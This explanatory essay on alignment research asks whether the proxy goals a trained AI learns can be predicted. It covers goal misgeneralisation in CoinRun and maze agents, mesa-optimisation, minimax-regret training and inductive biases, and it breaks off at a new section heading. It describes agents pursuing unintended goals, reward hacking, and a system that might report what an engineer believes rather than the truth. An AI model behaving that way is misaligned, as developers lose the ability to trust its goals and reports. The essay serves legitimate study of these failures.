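# Can we predict which proxy goals a trained AI system will learn?

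## What proxy goals are and what predicting them means

Developers build a modern AI system by choosing a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a training process that adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs score well on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, a number that the system receives for what it does in an environment. Training often produces systems that behave as though they had goals, steering around obstacles and heading for the same sort of outcome from many starting points. Developers do not write these goals into the system. A proxy goal is a goal that differs from the intended one but can survive training because it leads to nearly the same behaviour there. In some new situation, it leads to different behaviour.

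The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents got past the obstacles as competently as before, but ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training (called "out of distribution"). In the more familiar kind of failure, the system stops acting competently in such situations. Langosco and colleagues thought goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

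In hindsight, it seems unsurprising that those agents learned to "go right". Could anyone have predicted it? More generally, could a developer use the data, the reward, the network's architecture, the order of training and the sources of randomness in training to predict which proxy a system will learn? If so, how useful would such predictions be to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend?

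### Two optimisers and two objectives

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Planning algorithms fit this definition, and so does gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which searches through settings of a network's parameters by repeatedly adjusting each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

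Training may also produce a network that is itself an optimiser, because it runs a search of its own. The training process is then called the base optimiser, and the loss or reward it works to improve is the base objective. The trained network is called a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses to choose among its own outputs is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, and does not refer to a smaller agent inside it. Many trained networks are not mesa-optimisers. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs is produced by optimisation but in general does not optimise anything itself.

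Developers set the base objective directly, but they cannot do the same for the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the base optimiser found that did well in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. If the base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, then in those mazes it is equivalent to an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may go to a door or, just as skilfully, to the red objects.

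There can also be a gap between the base objective and what the developers wanted, since a reward can be badly chosen. Hubinger and colleagues call closing this gap "outer alignment" and closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective "inner alignment". Either gap can make a proxy goal differ from the intended goal.

### Why selection by output leaves the goal open

Hubinger and colleagues compress the difficulty into two lines:

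$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ is its policy (the rule that maps its observations to actions) and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The left-hand expression describes training, which looks for the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. The right-hand expression describes the network, which computes the policy that does best by its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects training only through the policy, so two parameter settings that contain different mesa-objectives but compute the same policy on the training data get the same score, which gives no reason to prefer either.

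The formula assumes that the network finds the best policy for its objective, which real networks do not do. In practice, one goal may be easier to pursue well than another, and this can affect the score, but the basic point still holds.

Richer training data can sometimes separate two goals, as a few blue doors would have done in the red-door example. Another toy example from the same paper presents a harder case. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so an observer could not tell them apart. The training data still show that the reward comes from the lamp, because it arrives when the lamp lights, ten seconds after the press. But selection by output does not use this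 information, because neither agent needs it to act well.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a different design, in which developers train one component directly to predict the reward and a hand-written planner acts on its predictions. Training would then penalise wrong predictions even when they led to the right action, including a prediction that the reward comes at the press, which gets the timing wrong. But training would not determine what the component predicts in situations unlike any it had met. The rest of a system may also learn a different proxy from the one its reward predictor learns. Langosco and colleagues found this in the CoinRun agents, where the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned different proxies.

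When two goals score equally well, something else must determine which one a system learns. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger said this was inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. This was also why he defined optimisers by their internals. He argued that we need to know what a solution looks like inside to ask whether gradient descent favours it, for instance because it is simple. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that behaviour should be easier to predict, because training mostly selects on behaviour and researchers can say little about what goes on inside networks. Hubinger accepted those reasons but replied that the competing solutions all behave the same way in training. That seems right, but a forecaster could still ignore internals and study how similar systems behaved in new situations.

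### How a proxy can come to match the intended goal

Hubinger and colleagues describe rough classes of mesa-objectives that only appear to match the base objective. The most relevant class here is proxy alignment, which they define in terms of cause and effect. They illustrate its simple cases with two cleaning robots.

One robot optimises the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It scores well in training because sweeping cleans the floor, but if it is given a way to scatter the dust back afterwards, it will do so in order to sweep again. The paper calls this side-effect alignment, because pursuing the mesa-objective raises the base objective as a by-product. The other robot optimises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the floor is the easiest source of dust, so the robot cleans the floor to collect it. When it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.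 This is instrumental alignment, in which pursuing the base objective raises the mesa-objective.

Side-effect and instrumental alignment are both special cases of a more general one. In a graph with a node for each attribute of the task and an arrow from each cause to its effects, the base objective and the mesa-objective are both nodes. The general case requires them to have a common ancestor, some node $X$ such that raising $X$ raises them both in the training environment. The network raises $X$ to increase the mesa-objective, and this also increases the base objective. If $X$ is the mesa-objective itself, the result is side-effect alignment, and if $X$ is the base objective, it is instrumental alignment. The vacuuming robot is also an example of the general case if $X$ is running the vacuum over the floor, which both cleans the floor and fills the bag.

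Hubinger and colleagues list two other ways a network can appear aligned. It may have an imperfect copy of the base objective because it cannot represent the exact one. Or it may behave well by mistake. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence might clean a room because it wrongly believes that dirt stops existing when cleaned up. The robot would stop cleaning once it learned that the dirt still exists.

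If we already know which proxy a network has learned, we can use the graph to predict where its behaviour will go wrong, which is wherever an arrow that held in training no longer holds. The classification does not tell us which of the many nodes linked to the reward a network will learn to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons to expect some kinds of proxy more than others, but they also wrote that there was no complete theory of what makes a network only seem aligned.

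### The prediction problem

Let $T$ stand for the training parameters, meaning everything that the developer or chance sets in training: data, environments, reward, architecture, optimiser, the order of the stages, and the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the initial weights. Let $G$ be a set of candidate goals. A method of prediction is then a map

$$T \longmapsto P(g \mid T), \qquad g \in G,$$

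from training parameters to a probability distribution over goals. If $T$ includes the seed, then the run is in principle repeatable and the probabilities express only the forecaster's ignorance. If the seed is left open, they also have to cover real differences between one run and the next.

The nearest thing to this in a published experiment is the set-up of Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, say a red cross, some of them in a single stage and some in two stages with different target objects. Afterwards they placed each agent in mazes that held two objects and ran 100 episodes for each pair, counting how often it reached one object first, how often the other, and how often neither within 200 steps. Those frequencies are the agent's preference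 function, $\hat\Pi$. The task is to produce a predicted function $\Pi$ from the description of the training alone. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(\hat\Pi \,\|\, \Pi) = \sum_x \hat\Pi(x)\,\log\frac{\hat\Pi(x)}{\Pi(x)},$$

where $x$ runs over the possible outcomes, averaged over training histories and pairs of objects. It is zero for a perfect prediction. Suppose an agent picks the cross over the ring nine times in ten. A forecast of even odds then costs about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and a forecast with the odds the wrong way round costs about 1.76, so confident error is expensive.

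Brown and Young's preference function measures how often one trained agent makes each choice, which is not quite the same as $P(g \mid T)$, how often training of a given sort yields each goal. They trained only one agent for each of the 108 training histories without distracting objects, so we cannot tell from those agents how much a second run would have differed.

Brown and Young tested whether there was anything goal-like to predict. Nothing in training constrained how an agent should choose between two objects it had never encountered together, so its choices might have followed no consistent order. They gave each object a single score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, so choices in new situations largely followed a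 ranking, at least in these mazes.

We can distinguish three grades of success in predicting proxy goals, using another experiment by Langosco and colleagues as an example. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

The least demanding grade of prediction is to name the likely family of goals. "It will learn to go to a place rather than to an object" would have been a correct forecast here. But a family can be too broad to be useful. "Some goal that correlates with reward" is true of nearly any agent that trains successfully. A family forecast is useful only to the extent that it rules out goals that would have fitted the training data just as well.

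The next grade of prediction attaches probabilities to the possible goals. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) does this for an imagined near-future AI system called Agent-3. It distinguishes six families of goals, including those in the developers' written specification, the pursuit of reward itself, and proxies (which it groups with generally useful aims such as acquiring resources). It then gives three people's credences that each family will feature prominently in the system's behaviour. The three gave 50%, 80% and 50% for proxies, and 50%, 5% and 20% for the pursuit of reward. The figures can add up to more than 100% because several goals may feature at once. The tenfold disagreement about reward, among people who worked on the same document, suggests that the numbers rest on judgement more than on any shared method. Kokotajlo himself calls the prediction of which concepts become goals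 "more an art than a science (if even that)". Checking such probabilities also requires many trained systems, which is possible with toy mazes but not with Agent-3.

The hardest grade of prediction is naming the exact goal of one particular model. Kokotajlo describes the cheese agent's goal as going to the top-right corner unless already there, and in that case getting the cheese. He points out that "get the cheese if it is in the top-right corner, otherwise avoid it" would have fitted the training equally well. Predicting which such rule an agent will learn requires far more than predicting a preference for places. It may even be impossible when the lower grades are achievable. Suppose half of all training runs learned one goal and half learned another, depending on the random seed in a way nobody could discern. A forecast of even odds would be exactly right for the runs as a whole, but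 nobody could make a better forecast for a single run.

### Goals inferred from behaviour

The claims so far about mazes and coins rest on what agents did. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, or more exactly, the one that a perfect method of inferring objectives from behaviour would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, the uninteresting one of behaving like a bottle cap. A system can therefore have a behavioural objective without performing search or storing an objective.

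Definitions of goal misgeneralisation are behavioural in the same way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the coin game, requires only that the agent act like a maximiser of some other reward both in training and in the new situations, while acting like a maximiser of the true reward in training alone. Langosco and colleagues add a test of whether a system is pursuing anything at all. They compare two explanations of the paths an agent takes: that it is pursuing some reward function, or that it is a mere device following a fixed rule. If the first gives the observed paths a higher probability on average and the agent still earns little reward, the case is one of goal misgeneralisation. The candidate reward functions then receive probabilities by Bayes' rule,

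$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\tau$ is the observed path and $\eta(R)$ the plausibility of the goal $R$ beforehand. Even after training, then, this method yields a spread of possible goals, and the spread depends on what the experimenter thought plausible to begin with. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the tall, left-facing wall at the end of the level instead of simply going right. It took Langosco and colleagues additional experiments to favour "go right".

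The clearest evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the first evidence from a network's internals that an agent can learn to plan without a built-in planner. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues partly reverse-engineered a network of the same design and found channels (groups of activations) that mark, for each square, the direction a box will later move. These directions form paths, which the network extends forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It trims a path that runs into an obstacle so that another can replace it. When the researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 path-carrying channels at each step, the share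 of levels solved dropped by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Altering the box-movement channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3% of attempts.

That is strong evidence that one small network plans in one game, but weaker evidence that it has a mesa-objective. The network represents the target squares, and its plans start partly from them, but it is debatable whether this amounts to an explicit objective that it uses to compare plans. Most claims that an agent has learned a particular proxy are about the agent's choices and lack a comparable account of what happens inside the network.

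Even if people ultimately care only about behaviour, whether a system pursues a goal or follows habits affects how far its behaviour can be extrapolated. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in new situations, because it computes its actions from that objective. A network that had only learned a habit of moving right might stop if the scenery changed enough. The blog post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes a similar point about reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward. A system that coherently seeks reward and one with a patchwork of narrow habits may exploit the same flaws in training, but only the first is likely to look for new ways to get reward later. A behavioural forecast is therefore more trustworthy in situations similar to those where it has been tested.

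Behavioural goals are still useful, because correctly predicting a system's choices tells us something real about it, whatever mechanism produced them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) deliberately extends the idea of goal misgeneralisation to policies with no explicit planning, and Hubinger and colleagues say they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

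### Whether structure exists and whether it matters

One disagreement researchers can have about prediction is whether training parameters shape the resulting goal regularly enough for someone to predict it better than a sensible guess would. Langosco and colleagues warned that if complex tasks are rife with proxies, it "may be very hard to predict" what objectives trained systems will have. Brown and Young conclude from their maze experiments that the goal's dependence on training history has a structure they can capture. Experiments can narrow this disagreement, at least for systems small enough to train by the hundred.

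People may also agree that structure exists but disagree about whether knowing it would help much. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to study the structure they were interested in, which no developer could do with its largest model. A developer might find it easier to add training situations that separate the likely goals than to forecast which goal would win without them. Motives might also change after training through a system's own reflection. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that its framework leaves out this influence, which might be the dominant one. But a forecast of only the family of goals a system will learn may be enough to tell a developer which situations to add. Evidence about whether structure exists therefore does not by itself settle whether knowing it would help.

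## When training does not separate the proxy from the intended goal

A developer who wants to rule out a proxy can add distinguishing situations to training, in which pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. In an early test of how many are needed, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on CoinRun, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place instead of at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often an agent missed the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

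A program generated the training levels, so their layouts already varied. This variety taught the agents to run and jump competently in levels they had never seen. It did not separate the coin from the end of the level, because the coin was always there. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this sort of variety is a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, since an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorise a sequence of moves and fail elsewhere. The other precondition is that a suitable proxy exists. Even when both preconditions are met, an agent may not learn the proxy.

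An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so measuring the failure requires a baseline. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected it in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly, while an agent that moved rightwards at random collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a similar check, estimating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

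Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent had learned "go right" or "go to the wall" by putting it in levels where it could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right, although its critic, which estimates reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. A few randomly placed coins in training would have penalised both proxies.

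The number of training situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal can be a poor guide, on its own, to which one a system learns. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Once the region covers more than a couple of squares, the cheese is away from the exact corner in most training levels. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner ends up only a few steps from the cheese, so pursuing the proxy delays it very little.

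Modest variation in coin placement had more effect in CoinRun, possibly because an agent that runs past the coin can lose the whole reward. In a replication that Shah, Varma and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

### How rare distinguishing situations must be for a proxy to survive

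Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave a mathematical account of when a proxy can survive. Let $V^R(\pi;\ell)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects in level $\ell$ under the intended reward $R$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\tilde R$ be the reward that an agent would receive if the proxy were the real goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

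$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\ell)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\ell).$$

A level is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible score on the intended goal. The definition is one-sided because it only matters whether training ever penalises pursuing the proxy, not whether the proxy's reward would penalise pursuing the intended goal.

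The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and a larger value, $\beta$, in deployment. Because training has limited time and rarely finds the best policy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may return any policy whose average score is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Their Theorem 1 is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then at least one of the policies that training may return is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best intended score there. The proof is short. Take a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, and since scores run from 0 to 1, it can lose at most 1 in each of the others. If $\bar G$ is its average loss in the distinguishing training levels, its average loss over all of training is

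$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\,\bar G\ \le\ \alpha\ \le\ \varepsilon,$$

which is within the tolerance.

For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and the cheese is in the corner in 9,900 of 10,000 training mazes. A mouse that always fetches the cheese scores 1 in every maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 1 in those 9,900 mazes and 0 in the other 100, assuming it never comes across the cheese by accident. Training may return anything that averages at least 0.98, so it may return the corner-seeking mouse, which averages 0.99. In mazes where the cheese is away from the corner nine times in ten, that mouse's average falls to 0.1, while the cheese-fetching mouse still scores 1.

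The inequality also explains why the share of distinguishing levels matters only in combination with the reward lost in each one. If the mouse lost 0.5 instead of 1 by going to the corner in each distinguishing level, the corner-going behavior could survive at a share of 4%, because $0.04 \times 0.5$ is still 0.02. This fits the mazes where the cheese was always near the corner, in which distinguishing levels were common but the mouse lost little reward by going to the corner.

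Raising $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee the intended goal either. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 5% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses 0.05, which exceeds the tolerance. But a mouse that fetches the cheese in three fifths of those mazes and goes to the corner in the rest loses only 0.02, so training may still return this mouse, which has learned the intended goal incompletely.

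Theorem 1 is about what is possible. The cheese-fetching mouse is also within the tolerance, and mice with quite different proxies may be too. A forecaster can use the theorem to decide which proxies to keep on the list, but not to predict which of these mice training will produce, or how often. That would require knowing the inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out.

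### Three small worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of maze, adapting environments that Langosco and colleagues had used. In one, Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earns reward, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues had trained their agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys pictured in its inventory display.

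With the new versions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could precisely control the share of distinguishing levels, $\alpha$. They varied it from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training, on a fixed mixture of levels, produced agents that pursued the intended goal.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
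|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents remained competent. They still did well in ordinary levels, and in levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, they did well by the proxy. In those levels, the mouse reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than it could use.

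In two of the three new environments, 2% would have been too little, which makes the figure from CoinRun look less like a general rule. Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 2%, so their experiment did not show where the failure returns.

Nobody could have calculated the 10% and 1% thresholds from Theorem 1 without knowing $\varepsilon$, which is how far short of the best score training happens to stop. Developers do not choose $\varepsilon$, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the thresholds by training agents. They also tested one prediction of the theory, that longer training should lower $\varepsilon$ and so make a proxy harder to sustain. With a share of 0.1% in Cheese on a Dish, agents misgeneralised after the usual 200 million steps but gradually stopped doing so when training continued. At lower shares the extra training helped less and less, and even 1.5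 billion steps did not fix the problem.

Another experiment in the same environment varied how prominent the dish was in the agent's input, a factor the theorem leaves out. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut the six dish grids to one, ordinary training became fairly robust even at small values of $\alpha$. Adding grids made training much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish. The extra grids gave the agent no new information and did not change the reward or the share of distinguishing levels, so the dish's greater prominence was enough to change which goal the agents learned.

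### Looking for the levels where the agent does worst

If the trouble is that distinguishing levels are rare, one remedy is to search for them and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this through regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score that the agent actually gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\ell)-V^{R}(\pi;\ell).$$

Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax expected regret training instead looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. For each policy, the worst case is the mixture of levels that an imagined adversary would pick to make that policy's regret as high as possible. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret is 1. Against the mouse that went to the corner in two fifths of those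 mazes, the adversary would choose only that two fifths.

By Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best intended score in deployment. A policy that acts optimally in every level has no regret on any mixture, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture, including the deployment mixture. This argument doesn't depend on $\alpha$ or on which proxy is involved, so a developer could in principle use the method without predicting any proxy. Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on every possible mixture is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum.

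An adversary that looks for low scores instead of high regret can collect levels that are impossible to solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, walls typically cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary collected, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The resulting agents failed even in ordinary mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from. Looking for high regret avoids this problem because the best possible score in an unsolvable maze is zero, so the agent's regret is zero too.

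The guarantee requires that the deployment levels are among those the adversary can choose, that the reward favours the intended goal in them, and that the agent can see which level it is in. If the cheese were hidden behind one of two doors, no policy could make the best choice in both versions of the maze, so some regret would be unavoidable and the guarantee would weaken.

In practice, the adversary is a program that must find high-regret levels by trial and error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such programs. The simpler one, robust prioritised level replay, draws levels from the ordinary training mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates for the agent to train on. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, so when it finds a rare high-regret level, it can fill the store with variations of it.

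Both programs need the best possible score for each level. The researchers tried both a practical estimate (the highest score the agent had ever achieved in that level) and an exact value calculated by solving the maze. Exact values are usually available only in toy environments.

All the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents in Cheese in the Corner when 1% of levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact scores did well in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Training with the regret-based methods took about twice as long as ordinary training.

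The other combinations failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough, because the adversary seldom found one to keep. It never found one when the training mixture contained none, and in the main experiments the researchers had restricted ACCEL's edits so that they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers let edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL succeeded even from a training mixture with no distinguishing levels. The adversary therefore did not need information about the proxy, but it did need a way to produce levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

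The worst result came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, and an agent is unlikely to score well by luck. If it has never done well in a level, the estimate of the best possible score there is too low, and so is the estimated regret. The adversary then passes over the levels the agent most needs. Even where training largely worked, some agents reliably fetched the cheese from most of the maze but not from certain squares, as the researchers found when they kept the walls fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions.

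### When training contains no distinguishing situations

For some intended goals and proxies, no situation available in training can separate the two. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde U$ if the two have the same set of optimal policies under every condition available in training. The objectives diverge substantially if, under some other condition, every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$.

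Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may return any agent that behaves optimally in all the training conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, this method may return an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in new conditions. The proof describes an agent that always does what is best for $\tilde U$, in training and outside it. Because of the ambiguity, everything it does in training is also best for $U$, so the method may return it. When the objectives diverge in new conditions, the agent competently pursues $\tilde U$ at the expense of $U$.

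This argument does not depend on a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The agent already behaves perfectly in training, so a better optimiser or a longer run would give no reason to reject it. An adversary restricted to the training conditions would not help either, because the agent has no regret in any of them. In Theorem 1, a proxy can remain because distinguishing situations are rare and optimisation is imperfect, but the lemma shows that a proxy can remain however good the optimisation is if training contains no such situations.

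Friedl and colleagues wanted the lemma for the practical question of how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including about things its developers cannot check. In their example, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If all the labels are right, a system that reports whether code is correct gives the same answers during training as one that reports what the engineer would think. The two give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The developers cannot easily add such code to the training data with the right label, because they would need to notice the flaw first.

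The problem gets worse if the engineer does make mistakes in training and the system can learn to predict them. The training data then contain situations that separate the two goals, but the reward in those situations favours predicting the engineer's answer. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that every agent that behaves optimally by that reward will give the engineer's answer instead of its own best guess. Adding situations that separate the goals therefore helps only if the reward in them is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assume a reliable reward in the levels that distinguish the goals, and they acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases.

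The word "impossibility" in the paper's title is a little stronger than what the lemma establishes for goals in general. The lemma shows that a bad outcome is possible when the training method might return any of the agents that tie for the best score. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may return either, so the condition depends partly on the developers' ignorance. Real learning methods are more likely to produce some policies than others that score equally well, as the extra grids for the dish showed. The lemma would not apply to a developer who knew these tendencies well enough to rule out the bad agent.

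## Why cheap, simple and easily learned proxies are favoured

When several goals earn the same reward in training, a forecaster needs to know which of them the learning method tends to produce. Hubinger and colleagues gave three reasons why training might produce a proxy more often than the intended goal. The proxy may take less computation to pursue, it may have a shorter description, and it may become useful earlier in training because it relies on fewer other parts of the network. These were informal, untested hypotheses about mesa-optimisers. Researchers have since tested related ideas on image classifiers and language models, where computation and simplicity are easier to measure.

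### Proxies that save computation

In Keys and Chests, an agent that cares only about opened chests has to work out, whenever it sees a key, that the key will be useful later. An agent that values keys for their own sake can skip this step. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation. In effect, the base optimiser does the working out once, over the course of training, and the network need not repeat it in every episode. The network can then spend its limited computation on planning a route, and it avoids the mistakes it might have made in working out what keys are for. (They compare animals, which seek food and avoid pain without having to reason about reproduction.)

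Pre-computation helps only if the link between the proxy and the reward stays fairly stable throughout training, though it need not be perfect. Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure towards proxies in complex environments, where pre-computation saves more work and there are more candidate proxies.

Suppose that success in an episode earns 1 and failure earns 0. Pursuing the proxy leads to success in a share $q$ of training episodes. A network pursuing the exact goal succeeds in a share $r(c)$, which depends on the amount of computation $c$ it can use. If training selects for the average score, it favours the proxy when

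$$q > r(c).$$

Suppose pursuing the proxy earns the reward in a fraction $q = 0.95$ of episodes. If the network can work out what the exact goal requires in only 90% of episodes, pursuing the proxy earns 0.05 more reward on average. If more computation raises the 90% to 98%, pursuing the exact goal earns 0.03 more. But if training also penalises running time, and the penalty for the extra computation is more than 0.03, training favours the proxy again, even though pursuing the exact goal would earn more reward.

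In this invented example, the proxy initially outscores the exact goal even though 5% of training episodes distinguish the two. Without more computation, the network fails 10% of the time when it pursues the exact goal, so a developer would have to raise the share of distinguishing episodes above 10%. With the extra computation and no penalty, any share above 2% would be enough. The number of distinguishing situations a developer needs therefore depends partly on how capable the network is. Real networks may also combine the two goals, following the proxy except in cases they recognise as exceptions, which could outscore either goal alone.

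### Proxies with short descriptions

Learning methods also tend to find solutions that take little information to specify. Developers cause some of this tendency deliberately, for example by penalising large weights, and some comes from the architecture. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this tendency favours proxies because many proxies fit the training data and there is only one base objective, so at least a few proxies will probably have shorter descriptions. They expect the difference to be especially large when the network's inputs contain little information about the base objective. The network would then have to store a full description of that objective, whereas it could define a proxy using something it already detects, such as redness.

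Penalising long descriptions and penalising long running times can favour different goals. A network could store only an instruction to find out what its developers are rewarding and pursue that. The instruction is short, but following it takes a lot of computation in every episode. Another network could store a list of fifty ready-made proxies, which takes more space but less time. The table gives the predictions that follow from Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning when a developer strengthens either penalty.

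| Stronger penalty on | Does the network become a mesa-optimiser? | If it does, which objectives gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Less likely, because search is slow | Proxies that need little working out in each episode |
| Description length | More likely, because a search procedure can replace many separate rules | A simple proxy, or the base objective if the inputs make it easy to identify |

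A penalty on running time makes mesa-optimisers rarer, but it also makes those that do arise more likely to pursue proxies.

Most networks have limited running time even without an explicit penalty, because they must produce an output after a fixed number of steps. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network that can save and recall intermediate results has more time to compute. The same should apply to language models that write out long reasoning before they act, so pre-computation might matter less for them.

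### Proxies that need fewer working parts

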